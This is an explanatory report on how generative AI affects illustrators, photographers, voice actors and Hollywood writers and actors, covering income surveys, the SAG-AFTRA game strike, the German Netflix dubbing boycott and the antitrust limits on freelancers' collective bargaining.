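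A later survey by the Nikkei newspaper and Japan's Freelance Association found that 22% of about 300 visual creators had lost income to AI in the past year, as Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reported. That is nearly double the 12% in the earlier, larger survey, but chance and differences between the surveys could account for the entire gap. The smaller survey covered people such as illustrators and webtoon artists, whose work AI image generators imitate directly, while the larger one included other creative professions. The larger survey's two percentages also add up to exactly 12%, so that figure seems to leave out anyone who lost less than a tenth of their income, whereas the 22% includes any loss. With 300 people, chance alone could also move the result by about five points either way.

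Unlike the larger survey, the smaller one also covered income gains. In it, 9% of respondents said AI had raised their income, and 49% reported no change. Of those whose income fell, 40% said clients had replaced orders with AI and 24% blamed competitors who used it. One illustrator said companies had started to take away work on generic icons and simple designs.

In Britain, 58% of photographers who answered a survey by the Association of Photographers said they had lost work to AI, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI*. Only about 600 of an estimated 3,000 members replied, so the share among all members could range from 12%, if no one else had lost work, to 92%, if everyone else had. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone isn't enough to narrow the range. Respondents' income had also risen by 10% in a year. A photographer can lose one job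 to AI and still earn more than the year before, and a few large increases can raise the average while most incomes stay the same.

The survey's figure for money lost is unusable as reported. PetaPixel gives a total of "£1,012 million ($1.4M)" and a loss of £34,900 per person. At that rate, £1,012 million would need 29,000 victims, almost ten times the membership. If the true total was £1.012 million, as the dollar figure suggests, only 29 people would have lost money.

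Jiang and colleagues' survey of 378 artists has the most pessimistic answers. Of those who replied between October 2025 and January 2026, 54% said AI had reduced their income, 75% said it had made their jobs or clientele less secure, and 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn. Answers differed considerably depending on whether the question was about money the artists had received or about their prospects, and the 90% figure does not measure lost income.

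The researchers checked that most respondents were artists, for example by asking for a portfolio, which most surveys don't do. But they recruited respondents through a convention, friends and social media, and told them the survey was about AI's effect on their workplaces. As the researchers acknowledge, people with a grievance had more reason to take part. Of the respondents, 99% disliked generative AI and 85% never used it at work, so the survey is a good source on how committed opponents of AI are faring but a poor one on artists in general.

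The illustrators' directory Hireillo surveyed 1,500 illustrators worldwide, and The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* reports that median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the US and Britain but shrinking for part-timers. More illustrators also had jobs outside illustration. This may partly explain the rise in full-time earnings, because an illustrator who takes a second job after a bad year leaves the full-time group, which raises the median for those who remain.

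Forecasts are a different kind of evidence from these surveys, though the two often circulate together as if they were the same. UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* reports that music creators could lose 24% of their revenue by 2028, and people in film, television and video 21%. These figures are projections, not measured losses, and they don't cover illustrators.

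### Evidence of little net loss

US government statistics show much less damage. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) compares artistic occupations that are more and less exposed to AI from 2017 to 2024, using employers' payroll records and the American Community Survey, which includes the self-employed. Earnings in the more exposed occupations did not fall relative to the others. They may have risen slightly, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out no change. Employment in some of the exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023.

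Artists' hours changed more clearly than their earnings. Makridis writes in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* that hours began to rise in 2022 and stayed higher through 2024. One explanation he offers, in an article for the Association for Cultural Economics International, is that artists now go through more drafts and more rounds of coordination without being paid more. If so, hourly pay could fall even while annual income stays stable. For example, an artist whose earnings rise by 2% while her hours rise by 6% makes nearly 4% less an hour.

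For illustrators, this research has the same weakness as Siddiq and Zhang's study of Upwork, because its exposure scores measure what language models can do, not what image generators can do. Composers score 0.70, animators and special effects artists 0.54, and dancers 0.04. Dancers and actors also lost their live audiences in the pandemic and were getting them back in 2022 and 2023. That recovery alone could make employment in the exposed occupations appear to grow slowly by comparison.

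Makridis calls his findings "somewhat positive" in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026) and says they cover only the early days of the technology. They are good evidence against a general collapse in American artists' earnings by 2024. They don't rule out heavy losses among illustrators, who are a small part of the total, and they don't cover the two years since.

Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) argues most forcefully that AI is moving creative work around without reducing it. US job postings for creative professionals rose 8%, from roughly 10,500 in September 2025 to 11,300 in April 2026, and the share that asked for AI skills rose from 10% to 15%. Adobe sells both the software that most professional designers use and the AI features inside it, so it has a strong interest in convincing people that AI and creative jobs go together.

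The numbers would be weak evidence even from a neutral source. Adobe took the September postings from the job sites Indeed, Behance and Dribbble, but a policy change at Indeed forced it to switch to another supplier, Revelio Labs, for April. The 8% difference may therefore reflect the change of source rather than any change in hiring. The comparison is also between autumn and spring, more than three years after image generators came out, with no baseline from before 2022. Job postings also leave out the freelancers who do much of the work in illustration.

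Adobe's interviews and surveys are more useful than its hiring figures, partly because some of the results don't suit the company. Of the US creative professionals surveyed, 84.8% felt positive about using AI for brainstorming, but 46.2% were likely to call it a threat to their profession. Several said they were doing less social media work because clients now generated it themselves. An art director said her team could use AI for mock-ups but not to create people in finished advertisements. These accounts are consistent with clients continuing to pay only for the work that matters most to them.

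Adobe also estimates that about 12 million Americans are training to enter creative work, three times the number who are already in it or studying for it. Three-quarters of them consider AI essential to their plans. If one in ten succeeded, the field would grow by about 30%. Total creative employment could rise while established illustrators earned less, because they would be sharing the work with more people.

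## Voice actors

Voice actors work on video games, cartoons, dubbed films, audiobooks, advertisements, training videos and phone menus. AI competes with them through digital replicas, which imitate the voice or likeness of one identifiable performer, and synthetic performers, which are AI-generated voices or characters not copied from any one identifiable person. Illustrators face a similar threat when a generator imitates their style, but few have a contract that mentions it. Voice actors are better organised, and since 2024 they have used strikes and boycotts to get rules on AI. These rules are much stronger for replicas than for synthetic performers.

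### Which voice work AI replaces

The German voice actors' association VDS described the main techniques in its *Schriftliche Stellungnahme des Verbands deutscher Sprecher:innen*, a statement to a state parliament's inquiry into AI. Text-to-speech software reads a script aloud. A voice clone reads it in a particular person's voice. Speech-to-speech software converts one person's recording into another voice and keeps the timing and much of the expression. A studio using it still needs an actor, but one actor can perform a dozen parts, so other actors lose work.

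AI has probably replaced the most work in corporate narration. The buyer of a safety-training video wants a clear reading and can judge it in a minute. With AI, the buyer can also replace one sentence when a rule changes, without booking the narrator and studio again. Character work in games, animation and dubbing is harder to replace, because a director may want the same line played six ways and audiences get attached to a voice over several seasons.

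Apple began selling audiobooks with AI narrators in January 2023, and Audible later let self-published authors have an AI voice read their books. As with machine translation, some of this use displaces nobody, because many of these authors could never have afforded a narrator. It also gives blind readers, among others, books they could not otherwise have heard. But publishers that used to pay narrators and now use the same software do displace them.

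Union contracts mostly cover character work and larger advertising campaigns. SAG-AFTRA, the US union for actors and broadcasters, negotiates separate contracts for video games, television animation and advertising, and each binds only the companies that sign it. Much corporate narration, the work AI can most easily replace, is done by freelancers for small clients without the protection of a union contract.

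### What is known about their income

Evidence on voice actors' incomes is thin. US official statistics have no separate category for them. In Germany, the actors' union Bundesverband Schauspiel (BFFS) warned in September 2025 that employment was probably worse than during the pandemic, according to casting-network's *BFFS* (2025). In normal times, about 6,200 of the country's roughly 16,000 actors are working on any given day. But these figures combine theatre, film and microphone work, so they don't show how much dubbing work has fallen. They also don't separate the effect of AI from that of studios making fewer programmes.

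AI may also hurt voice actors differently from translators. Union minimums stop companies from cutting the rate for covered work, so AI would mainly reduce the number of sessions. A survey of voice actors' rates would miss this, and employers hold most of the booking records that would show it.

### The video game strike of 2024 and 2025

SAG-AFTRA's contract with the large game companies, the Interactive Media Agreement, was due to expire in November 2022, but the two sides kept extending it while they negotiated. In September 2023 members voted by 98.32% to authorise a strike. SAG-AFTRA reported that 34,687 people voted, a turnout of 27.47%, which implies about 126,000 eligible voters, far more than the number who act in games. The result showed that the wider union would support a strike, but it is weaker evidence of how many game performers were ready to give up work.

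The companies included Activision, Electronic Arts, Take-Two, Insomniac, Disney and WB Games. The union wanted wages that kept up with inflation, better safety and limits on AI. When talks stalled, it called a strike starting 26 July 2024. Sarah Elmaleh, a voice actor on the negotiating committee, later told Reuters that AI was "the centerpiece of our proposal package", according to TRT World.

#### Which performers the rules would cover

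One of the main disputes was over whom the AI rules would protect. A game character often combines the work of several people, such as an actor who records the voice and another who performs the running and falling in a motion-capture suit. In June 2024 SAG-AFTRA insisted that AI protections cover everyone who performed in games, including movement performers.

The companies' offers protected performers whom players could recognise. The union published its objections in *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025*, which described the rules for replicas made from outside material as four "gates". The performer had to have recently worked under a SAG-AFTRA contract. The replica had to be made from certain kinds of recording, or from a prompt containing the performer's name. It had to produce certain kinds of performance, and the result had to be recognisable by voice or appearance.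 A performer who failed any gate got no protection. According to the union, someone known only for the way they moved would fail the last gate.

The companies had practical reasons for this limit. They told the union that they lose track of performances during development, except for voices and cinematics (scripted, film-like scenes). They also said they had long created expressive characters without actors. If an animator blends fragments of 20 recorded walks and adjusts the result by hand, it is hard to say whose walk it is. The union answered that employers who reuse performances should keep records of them.

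#### Working during the strike

The union let members keep doing some game work during the long strike. They could work on games made under its contracts for smaller budgets, which already included AI terms, and for larger producers that signed an interim agreement accepting the union's AI terms. In November 2024 the union added a contract for translating foreign games into English, which producers could sign one project at a time, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025). These exceptions gave members some income and let the union argue that producers could accept its terms, but it still had to persuade the large companies.

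Both sides reached a tentative deal on 9 June 2025, and the union suspended the strike on 11 June, after 320 days. Members ratified the contract on 9 July by 95.04% to 4.96%, according to Comics Beat's *Video game industry actors pass SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* (2025). The contract raised minimum pay by 15.17% at once and by a further 3% in each of the next three Novembers, for a total of almost 26%. US consumer prices had risen by about 8% since the old contract was due to expire, so the first pay rise more than made up for inflation over that period.

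### What the game contract requires

The contract, which runs until 31 October 2028, sets minimum pay rates for replicas made mainly from work done under it. Performers usually negotiate their own fee for replicas made from other material, such as a podcast interview.

**Consent.** A company must get written consent before it uses a replica, either in a separate document or in a part of the contract that the performer signs separately. According to Technology Law's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, a law firm's guide, the company must describe the intended use in reasonable detail, including whether the replica will make up dialogue during play and whether it will have to use profanity or racial slurs. In most cases, a company cannot ask for consent to use the replica in future games when it first hires the performer. Someone who badly wants a part is likely to sign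 almost anything that comes with it. For franchises, however, a company can ask at the start for the right to use the voice in the sequels.

Within 90 days of a game's release, the company must tell performers which characters used their replicas and how it calculated their pay. The union plans to use these reports to find companies that break the rules. The reports could also become one of the few systematic records of how AI is used in voice work, although they cover only replicas.

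Companies pay one session fee for every 300 lines a vocal replica generates, counting about ten words as a line. The union's comparison chart valued six session fees at about $6,000, or around $1,000 each, so a replica that speaks 3,000 lines would earn the actor about $10,000. Whether that is cheaper than hiring the actor depends on how fast the actor works. An actor who records 150 lines per session would need 20 sessions for the same lines, which would cost about $20,000. With the replica, that actor would earn half as much but could spend the 20 sessions on something else.

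The rule is different when software generates a character's lines during play, which the contract calls real-time generation. The companies' final offer in May 2025, which SAG-AFTRA published as the *Last, Best, and Final A.I. Proposal* (2025), set the minimum for this at 7.5 session fees. For lines written in advance, that sum would pay for 2,250 lines. If 100,000 players each hear 50 new lines, the replica speaks five million lines for the same minimum. Most of those lines don't replace a performer's work, though, because a studio can't record answers to questions that players haven't asked yet. Performers can negotiate for more than the minimum.

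The companies had also wanted to buy unlimited use of a replica for three years at six times the minimum fee. This would have been a good deal for many performers, since most worked fewer than about seven sessions on a game contract. An actor needed for two sessions would have earned three times as much, but a lead needed for 20 would have earned 70% less. The companies could choose when to make the offer, so they would presumably have made it mostly to the leads. The union rejected the idea, and the companies seem to have dropped it a week later in the final offer that SAG-AFTRA published.

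A strike works because the employer can't finish its product without the strikers, but an employer that holds replicas of them may be able to. Under the contract, a strike suspends the performers' consent, so the company can't use the replicas to generate new material. The companies initially wanted performers to repay part of their fees before withdrawing consent, which the union warned could cost them $6,000 or more per game. However, performers can't withdraw a replica that generates live dialogue once it is part of a game. A future strike could therefore stop work on a new game while characters in existing games kept generating dialogue.

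### Voices that copy nobody

These rules apply only if the result is "objectively identifiable" as a particular performer. Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025), another law firm's guide, says a performance made with AI from an actor's likeness appears to be exempt if nobody could identify the actor in the finished game. The contract does not define that phrase, so the firm expects arguments with the union over borderline cases.

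Synthetic performers fall outside these rules almost by definition. A studio can ask an AI system for a tired detective in his fifties with a Boston accent, and if the resulting voice resembles nobody in particular, the studio needs no one's consent. The rule on prompts also leaves a gap. If a developer types in an actor's name, the result can count as a replica, but the contract's definition does not clearly cover a voice made by typing in the name of a character the actor played. The law may still protect the actor if the voice is recognisable.

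In their last offer, the companies acknowledged the "potential impact on employment" when AI performs roles that people would otherwise play, but they attached no limit or payment to this. The contract therefore gives performers a good deal of control over copies of themselves without requiring companies to hire them. A lead actor whose voice players know is hard to replace, but an actor who voices 12 guards and a shopkeeper is more exposed because players are unlikely to notice who plays them.

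Advertising performers got stronger terms in the contracts that SAG-AFTRA's board approved in 2025. Advertisers cannot train AI on performers' data without consent, and generating a performance with a replica costs 1.5 session fees, plus the usual fees each time the advertisement runs. A replica therefore costs more in fees than the person would, although it may still save studio time. The union says the contracts remove the economic advantages of using synthetic performers. A price rule like this is easier to agree on than a ban because it lets companies use synthetic voices for creative reasons while removing the incentive to use them just to save money.

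Most fees in these advertising contracts also rise, by 5%, 4% and 3% in successive years, or about 12.5% altogether. But a small business that uses a voice generator hasn't signed the contracts and owes none of these fees. As union work gets more expensive, companies outside the contracts have more to gain from using AI.

Actors in US television animation work under separate contracts, and in October 2026 they ratified new ones that last four years. In the game talks, the union had already drawn on the previous animation contracts for the rule that a company wanting to use a dead performer's replica must ask the estate or, if no representative can be found, the union itself. A four-year term gives both sides stability but makes it harder for actors to reopen terms that become outdated with the next generation of voice tools.

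### German dubbing and Netflix

Most German viewers watch foreign films and series dubbed, and a star usually keeps the same German voice from one film to the next. Streaming hits such as South Korea's *Squid Game* have raised demand for dubbing, according to Reuters' *German voice actors boycott Netflix over AI training concerns* (2026). In early January 2026, many German voice actors began refusing to work for Netflix because of a clause in its Assignment of Rights agreement. The voice actors' association VDS, which has fewer than 700 members, said the clause would let Netflix train AI on the actors' recordings.

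#### What the clause allows

The dispute is complicated because the actors' union BFFS had already negotiated AI rules with Netflix. Their agreement, *Netflix-KI-Regelung Synchron-Schauspiel* (2025), is stricter on synthetic voices than the American game contract. Netflix must get an actor's separate and explicit consent to use a replica of their voice for a role they were not hired to play. It needs the same consent to use a synthetic voice that resembles nobody but was made from the actor's recordings. An American game performer has no such right once the voice is unrecognisable.

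| | US video games | US advertising | Netflix dubbing in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to a replica | Written and specific | Informed consent | Separate and explicit |
| Synthetic voices | No consent if the voice is unidentifiable | Terms meant to remove the cost advantage | Separate consent if made from the actor's recordings |
| Minimum pay for a replica | One session fee per 300 lines | 1.5 session fees plus use fees | None in the AI agreement |

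But another paragraph of the German agreement seems to undo part of this. In it, actors give whatever consent the law requires for Netflix to work with AI systems, optimise them technically and improve their quality, using the actors' recordings. The paragraph doesn't mention "training", but VDS reads it as permission for that. *Netflix zahlt Sprechern mehr, der KI-Streit bleibt* (Schock, 2026) reports that Netflix told Reuters people had misunderstood the clause.

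Suppose Netflix trained a dubbing system on recordings of 1,000 German actors, and the system produced a new voice that sounded like none of them. On one reading, Netflix made that voice from all the actors' recordings and needs separate consent from each of them, which would make the system almost unusable. On the other, the actors have already agreed to the training and no single actor's recordings produced the voice, so the rule on synthetic voices would not apply to the kind of system most likely to replace dubbing actors. The agreement states that the paragraph leaves the consent rules intact, which supports the first reading but doesn't settle how to decide whose recordings a voice came from.

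Lawyers disagree too. VDS commissioned the law firm Spirit Legal, which concluded that the paragraph is too unclear to be valid in a standard contract and could undermine the consent rules. BFFS then commissioned the copyright scholar Artur-Axel Wandtke, who concluded that the firm's main conclusions relied on incorrect legal premises and that the agreement improved the actors' position. Each opinion supports the side that commissioned it, and only a court can settle the question.

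#### Two unions on opposite sides

The actors were divided over the boycott. Heise online's *Netflix Dubbing* reported that BFFS, which has more than 4,300 members across all kinds of acting, accused those behind the boycott of pressuring insecure colleagues. It warned that actors who refused to sign would lose roles, fees and the extra payments for successful productions. Slator's *German Voice Actors Challenge Netflix Over AI Dubbing* reported that VDS had initially given Netflix some praise, calling it the first streaming service to address AI in its contracts. VDS was disappointed that the company would not change the clause.

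In September 2026 VDS complained to Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, that Netflix was abusing its market position (Hesse, 2026, *Netflix unter Druck*). The association also supported several actors who complained to Berlin's data protection authority. These complaints were a way to challenge the contract without negotiating or needing every actor to join.

The warning about lost roles proved correct. Sascha Rotermund and Anne Helm, the German voices of the two leads in *Lupin*, reportedly refused to sign, and heise online's *Dispute over AI clause* reported that Netflix would replace them in the fourth season. *Netflix schafft sich ab* (Peters, 2026) reports that Netflix had changed German voices in both *Lupin* and *The Diplomat* by late November. Some of its other productions came out with no German soundtrack. VDS estimates that two-thirds of voice actors are refusing,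 though this is the association's own figure. If that is right, Netflix has still found enough actors among the remaining third to dub some of its best-known series.

The German actors had one advantage over the French translators who turned down post-editing. Viewers can hear when a familiar voice changes, so a refusal does Netflix some public harm. But other actors can take the work, as other translators could. In the American game strike, by contrast, the union barred its members from working for the struck companies, which could not recruit from a rival union that supported the deal.

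#### More money and the same clause

In November 2026 Netflix and BFFS agreed on higher payments for successful productions from 1 January 2027. According to figures from the trade magazine DWDL, reported by Schock, the annual pot will grow from €475,000 to €750,000. Of this, 82.5% will go to the 15 most successful series and the rest to the 15 most successful films. The top series will earn about €71,000, so 40 actors sharing it equally would each get less than €1,800. Netflix will also pay employer contributions to a pension fund for the dubbing it commissions. For actors who work for Netflix regularly, these contributions may be worth more over a career than the success payments.

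The new deal does not cover AI training, and the disputed clause remains. Actors who refuse to sign it get neither the work nor the higher payments. So far the boycott has made the clause a public issue and brought in two regulators, but the actors who took part have lost income.

#### A lawsuit over recordings already made

Matti Klemm, the German voice of Jason Momoa and Mahershala Ali, plans to sue over AI training on his recordings that he says has already happened. BÖRSE ONLINE reported that, according to VDS, Klemm asked Netflix what data it held on him, and the answer indicated that Netflix had trained AI systems on his recordings without his knowledge or consent. Klemm's lawyer says Klemm was not paid for this. Netflix did not comment on the planned suit but said its use of AI complies with the law. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties organisation, is supporting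 the case and expects to file it by the end of 2026.

The court case could matter more than the boycott. If the court finds that companies may train on recordings without asking, actors gain little protection by refusing to sign the new clause, since Netflix would not need the clause. If it finds that companies need consent, both unions could negotiate a price for that consent. That ruling would also raise the question of what Netflix owes for the recordings it has already used.

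### Dubbing actors in Mexico

Mexican voice actors' best-known campaign began after the country's electoral authority published a video with an AI copy of the voice of José Lavat, a well-known dubbing actor who had died in 2018. In July 2025 they demonstrated in Mexico City and asked the government to regulate voice cloning. Lavat could not refuse, and even a very good contract between a studio and a union would not have bound the electoral authority. This limit on contracts explains why performers have also campaigned for laws on voice and likeness.

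### The case for AI voices

Companies want AI voices for new features and easier revisions as well as to save on fees. With AI voices, a studio can offer players a character who can answer any question, which is new to them and impossible with recordings alone. AI voices also help when games change late in development. If a writer cuts a village from the map, a studio with a replica of an actor's voice can fix the 40 lines that mention it without bringing the actor back. Davis+Gilbert expects more producers to use AI for its potential savings, particularly where they can make replicas from existing recordings at a negotiated price. Smaller studios, which might otherwise release a game with text only, have more to gain than the large studios that the union went on strike against.

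Netflix argues that its agreement with BFFS strengthens protection for actors, and its section on replicas does strengthen it. According to its preamble, the agreement is also meant to keep German dubbing in production while the technology changes. AI dubbing could benefit viewers in smaller languages most. A series that 10,000 people would watch in Icelandic may never justify hiring a full cast, and AI could give them a dub that would otherwise not exist. German already has a large dubbing industry, so AI is much more likely to replace people there.

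Some performers want to license their voices. An actor can record in only one studio at a time, but a replica can be used on several projects at once, even when the actor is ill or has retired. Under the game contract, if a performer has authorised another company, such as a licensing platform, to supply the replica, the game company does not need to ask the performer again. VDS does not oppose all synthetic voices, and its statement to the state parliament includes a section on fair conditions for using them.

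One performer's consent to an AI replica can still affect other performers. In May 2025, during the strike, Epic Games added an AI Darth Vader to *Fortnite* that talked with players in the voice of James Earl Jones. Jones had died the previous year, and his family supported the project. SAG-AFTRA accepted that performers and their estates may license replicas, but filed a labour complaint because Epic's subsidiary had not bargained with the union over replacing human performers' work. Other actors had imitated Jones's Vader in games for years, and Epic did not need their consent.

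Licensing is worth most to voice actors whose voices audiences already know. Newcomers usually start with small parts, such as a guard with three lines, which are the easiest for synthetic voices to take over. If those parts disappear, newcomers lose some of the paid practice through which voice actors become well known enough for their voices to be worth licensing.

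## Hollywood's writers and actors, and why other occupations could not bargain like them

Screenwriters and screen actors negotiated rules on AI before film and television studios had replaced many of them with it. Most translators, copywriters and illustrators never negotiated, and video game performers got their rules in 2025, two and a half years after anyone could clone a voice from a short recording. Hollywood is therefore a rough test of whether bargaining early makes a difference.

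The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents screenwriters, and SAG-AFTRA represents screen actors and many voice actors. Each union negotiates with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios and streaming services as a group. The resulting contracts, called collective agreements, set terms for all the work they cover.

### The 2023 strikes

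The writers' strike began on 2 May 2023 and lasted 148 days. The actors joined them on 14 July and struck for 118 days. Streaming pay was at least as important as AI in both disputes.

Writers feared their own version of post-editing, in which a studio could generate a first draft with AI and hire a writer only to revise it, for much less than an original script costs, as *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) explains. Mike Schur, a television writer on the bargaining committee, thought studios might decide before the next negotiation, in 2026, that they didn't need writers at all. The studios said it was too early to negotiate over AI and that it could wait until 2026, Fortune (2023) reported.

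Under the writers' settlement, a company that hands a writer an AI-generated screenplay must treat that person as the first writer and can't pay only a rewrite fee, according to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members. The company must also disclose any AI material it supplies. Writers may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require it. Under a similar rule, a subtitling agency would owe the full translation fee even if it had machine-translated the subtitles first. The writers' rule doesn't stop a studio from ordering fewer scripts.

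The actors won control over digital copies of themselves. According to SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023), a studio needed an actor's consent to make a digital replica, and usually to use it in scenes the actor never played. For a film the actor was already working on, the studio generally had to pay for the number of days it estimated those scenes would have taken. The terms on synthetic performers were much weaker, requiring a studio to notify the union and bargain over payment, "if any".

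Neither settlement stopped studios from using old work to train AI. Fortune noted that studios could still train on scripts they owned, and the actors got only regular meetings to discuss payment. The studios probably found the other AI terms fairly easy to accept in 2023, because they were not yet relying on AI for scripts or performances.

### The 2026 contracts

The writers ratified their next contract on 24 April 2026 and the actors on 4 June, both without a strike. More than 90% of the actors who voted were in favour (Dalton, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA approves a four-year contract with studios and streamers*). Turnout was about 19%, so about one eligible member in six voted yes, and the result is weak evidence of what most actors think of the AI terms.

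Both contracts last four years instead of the usual three. The writers' negotiators accepted the longer term to get more money for their health fund, according to the WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. Writers can't reopen their terms until 2030 unless the studios agree. ChatGPT was less than four years old when the writers signed.

#### Scripts and training data

The writers kept all their 2023 protections but did not win payment for AI training. John August, a screenwriter on the negotiating committee, argued for this payment in The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*. He accepted that studios own the scripts. But writers already receive residuals, a payment each time a studio reuses their work, and August argued that licensing a script to an AI developer is another kind of reuse.

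Studios must now notify the union in writing when they license scripts for AI training. If asked, they must also discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but they don't have to agree to pay. Under the contract text that the WGA published, these duties apply only if an outside company pays for the licence and uses the scripts to train an AI system that it sells to the public to generate new material. A studio that trained its own private model on its scripts would not have to give notice under this clause, though it must still meet the union twice a year, if asked, to discuss how it uses AI.

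ArcaMax reported that the writers also wanted to raise the minimum number of people in a writers' room, the group that plans and drafts a series. The WGA's summary of the final deal lists no such increase. Instead, from 2027 more streaming and pay-television series will have to employ two writers besides the head writer during filming. Unlike the rules on AI drafts, this requires studios to employ a minimum number of writers, so it would protect some jobs even if AI could write a whole episode.

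#### Synthetic performers

SAG-AFTRA went into the talks wanting what people in Hollywood called the "Tilly tax", after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. Producers would pay a fee that made a synthetic performer as expensive as a person, according to Fortune (2026). The union's advertising contracts already had terms with a similar aim.

The studios refused, partly because they regarded synthetic performers as still hypothetical, two studio sources said in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. In the agreement, producers instead state that they don't intend to use a synthetic performer in a role a person would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. They must notify the union and bargain before using one. If they break these terms, the union can take them to arbitration, and damages can exceed what an actor would have earned.

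The value must also exceed what the producer could get from a digital replica of a real actor, who has to consent and be paid. For example, a producer who says a stunt is too dangerous for a person would have to explain why a replica of a stunt performer wouldn't do.

The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". A producer might argue that a cheaper cast lets them make a film they couldn't otherwise afford, and nobody yet knows whether an arbitrator would accept that. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, thinks the uncertainty will itself deter producers, and he expects the process to take about a month.

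How well the arbitration rule deters producers, compared with a tax, depends on how often they expect to lose. If a role would pay an actor $20,000, a Tilly tax would add $20,000 to the cost of using AI every time. If a producer expects a 30% chance of losing and damages of $50,000, the arbitration rule adds $15,000 on average, plus the delay. After a few rulings in producers' favour, it might add almost nothing. Crabtree-Ireland told AFP that the terms are not a complete ban but are "a very strong disincentive", according to France 24's *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI* (2026).

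The definition of a synthetic performer also has a gap. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), it covers only characters that no person voices. A character with an AI-generated face and a human voice therefore seems to fall outside it, so one actor might keep the voice work while another lost the on-screen work.

#### Replicas in other languages

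The actors also won tighter rules on replicas. Producers must now pay at least a day's minimum rate for a replica they did not make themselves, and they can't use replicas during a strike in place of actors who could refuse the work.

Another new rule may help people outside the union. Until now, studios could dub a film into another language with a replica of an actor's voice without asking, but they will need the actor's consent for films that start shooting from July 2027. If an American star refuses to be dubbed into German this way, the studio has one more reason to hire the star's usual German voice actor. But American actors may consent if the fee is good, and the studio could also use a synthetic voice instead.

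The directors' union also won AI terms in 2026, including an employer-funded training programme, according to *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, an update from Jackson Lewis, a law firm that advises employers.

### Where the bargaining power came from

The table compares the Hollywood unions' position with that of the other four occupations. It describes the usual case, and every cell has exceptions.

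| | Screenwriters and screen actors | Voice actors | Translators | Copywriters | Illustrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Employees, hired by the project | Employees on union jobs, otherwise freelance | Mixed, many freelance | Mixed, many freelance | Mostly freelance |
| Union contracts | Nearly all major-studio work | Games, animation, large advertisements | Very few | Almost none | Almost none |
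| Buyers | A few studios that bargain together | A few large companies, many small clients | Agencies, governments, many small clients | Thousands of businesses | Publishers, libraries, many small clients |
| Can they halt production? | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | No | No |
| Legal claim to what AI copies | Actors: voice and face. Writers: little, since studios own scripts | Own voice | Weak, since clients often own the text | Weak, since clients usually own the text | Copyright in pictures, but not in a style |
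| Buyers' tolerance of flaws | Low | Low for characters, high for narration | Depends on the text | High | High for generic images |

Copyright ownership does not seem to explain much about which groups bargained successfully. Illustrators usually have the best copyright claim of the five groups and have won almost nothing by bargaining, while screenwriters, who sign their copyright away, have some of the best AI terms anywhere. Copyright lets an artist sue after someone has copied a picture, but it doesn't make buyers negotiate beforehand.

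The number of buyers matters more. When the WGA wrote to studios in December 2024 to demand that they stop AI companies from using members' work, it had to address only seven chief executives. A copywriters' union would have to find thousands of marketing managers, most of whom buy a few articles a year. Having few buyers makes an industry-wide agreement possible, though it is not always good for workers, since each merger leaves writers and actors with one fewer studio to sell to.

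Studios also couldn't make new films and series without the striking writers and actors. They had finished ones in stock, which is one reason the writers had to stay out for nearly five months. By contrast, if every copywriter on Upwork stopped work tomorrow, many clients would use ChatGPT instead, and some would keep using it after the copywriters returned.

This advantage depends on how much imperfection buyers will accept, and it shrinks as AI improves. In 2023, a studio could not have released a series written and acted by AI that audiences would have paid for. If a studio can do so in 2030, a strike will cost it much less. This is probably the best argument for bargaining early, while workers are still hard to replace.

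Workers without a union also can't quickly form one and win a contract. UCLA IRLE (2026), a labour research institute, found that half of the bargaining units formed in California in 2024 still had no first contract by spring 2026. The LanguageLine interpreters, who began organising in 2024, have no contract either and have not yet won recognition. The Hollywood unions had been renewing their contracts for decades and only had to add a chapter on AI.

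### Why freelancers cannot set prices together

In the United States, freelancers who try to copy the Hollywood unions may break the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts treat price agreements between competitors as illegal even if the prices are reasonable. Congress later exempted workers' unions, because otherwise their wage agreements would count as price-fixing. But courts have mostly limited the exemption to employees, and since 1947 the main federal law on collective bargaining has excluded independent contractors. Self-employed translators are in this respect small businesses, so if 500 of them agree not to work below a certain rate, they are fixing prices.

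In 1983 about 100 lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, DC, stopped taking new cases until the city raised their hourly fees. The city gave in, but in 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that the lawyers had fixed prices illegally. In 1997 the Federal Trade Commission ruled against the International Association of Conference Interpreters for setting minimum daily rates in the United States. American associations can survey what members charged last year and publish model contracts, but they take a legal risk if they tell members what to charge next year.

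Whether antitrust law bars freelancers from bargaining collectively is less settled than it was. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that jockeys in Puerto Rico could refuse to race over pay even if they were independent contractors, because they were selling only their own labour. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission said it would not pursue contractors who bargain in this way. But the commissioners split three to two, and the two dissenters took control of the agency within days. Private companies can also sue for triple damages, so freelancers have little reason to rely on the policy.

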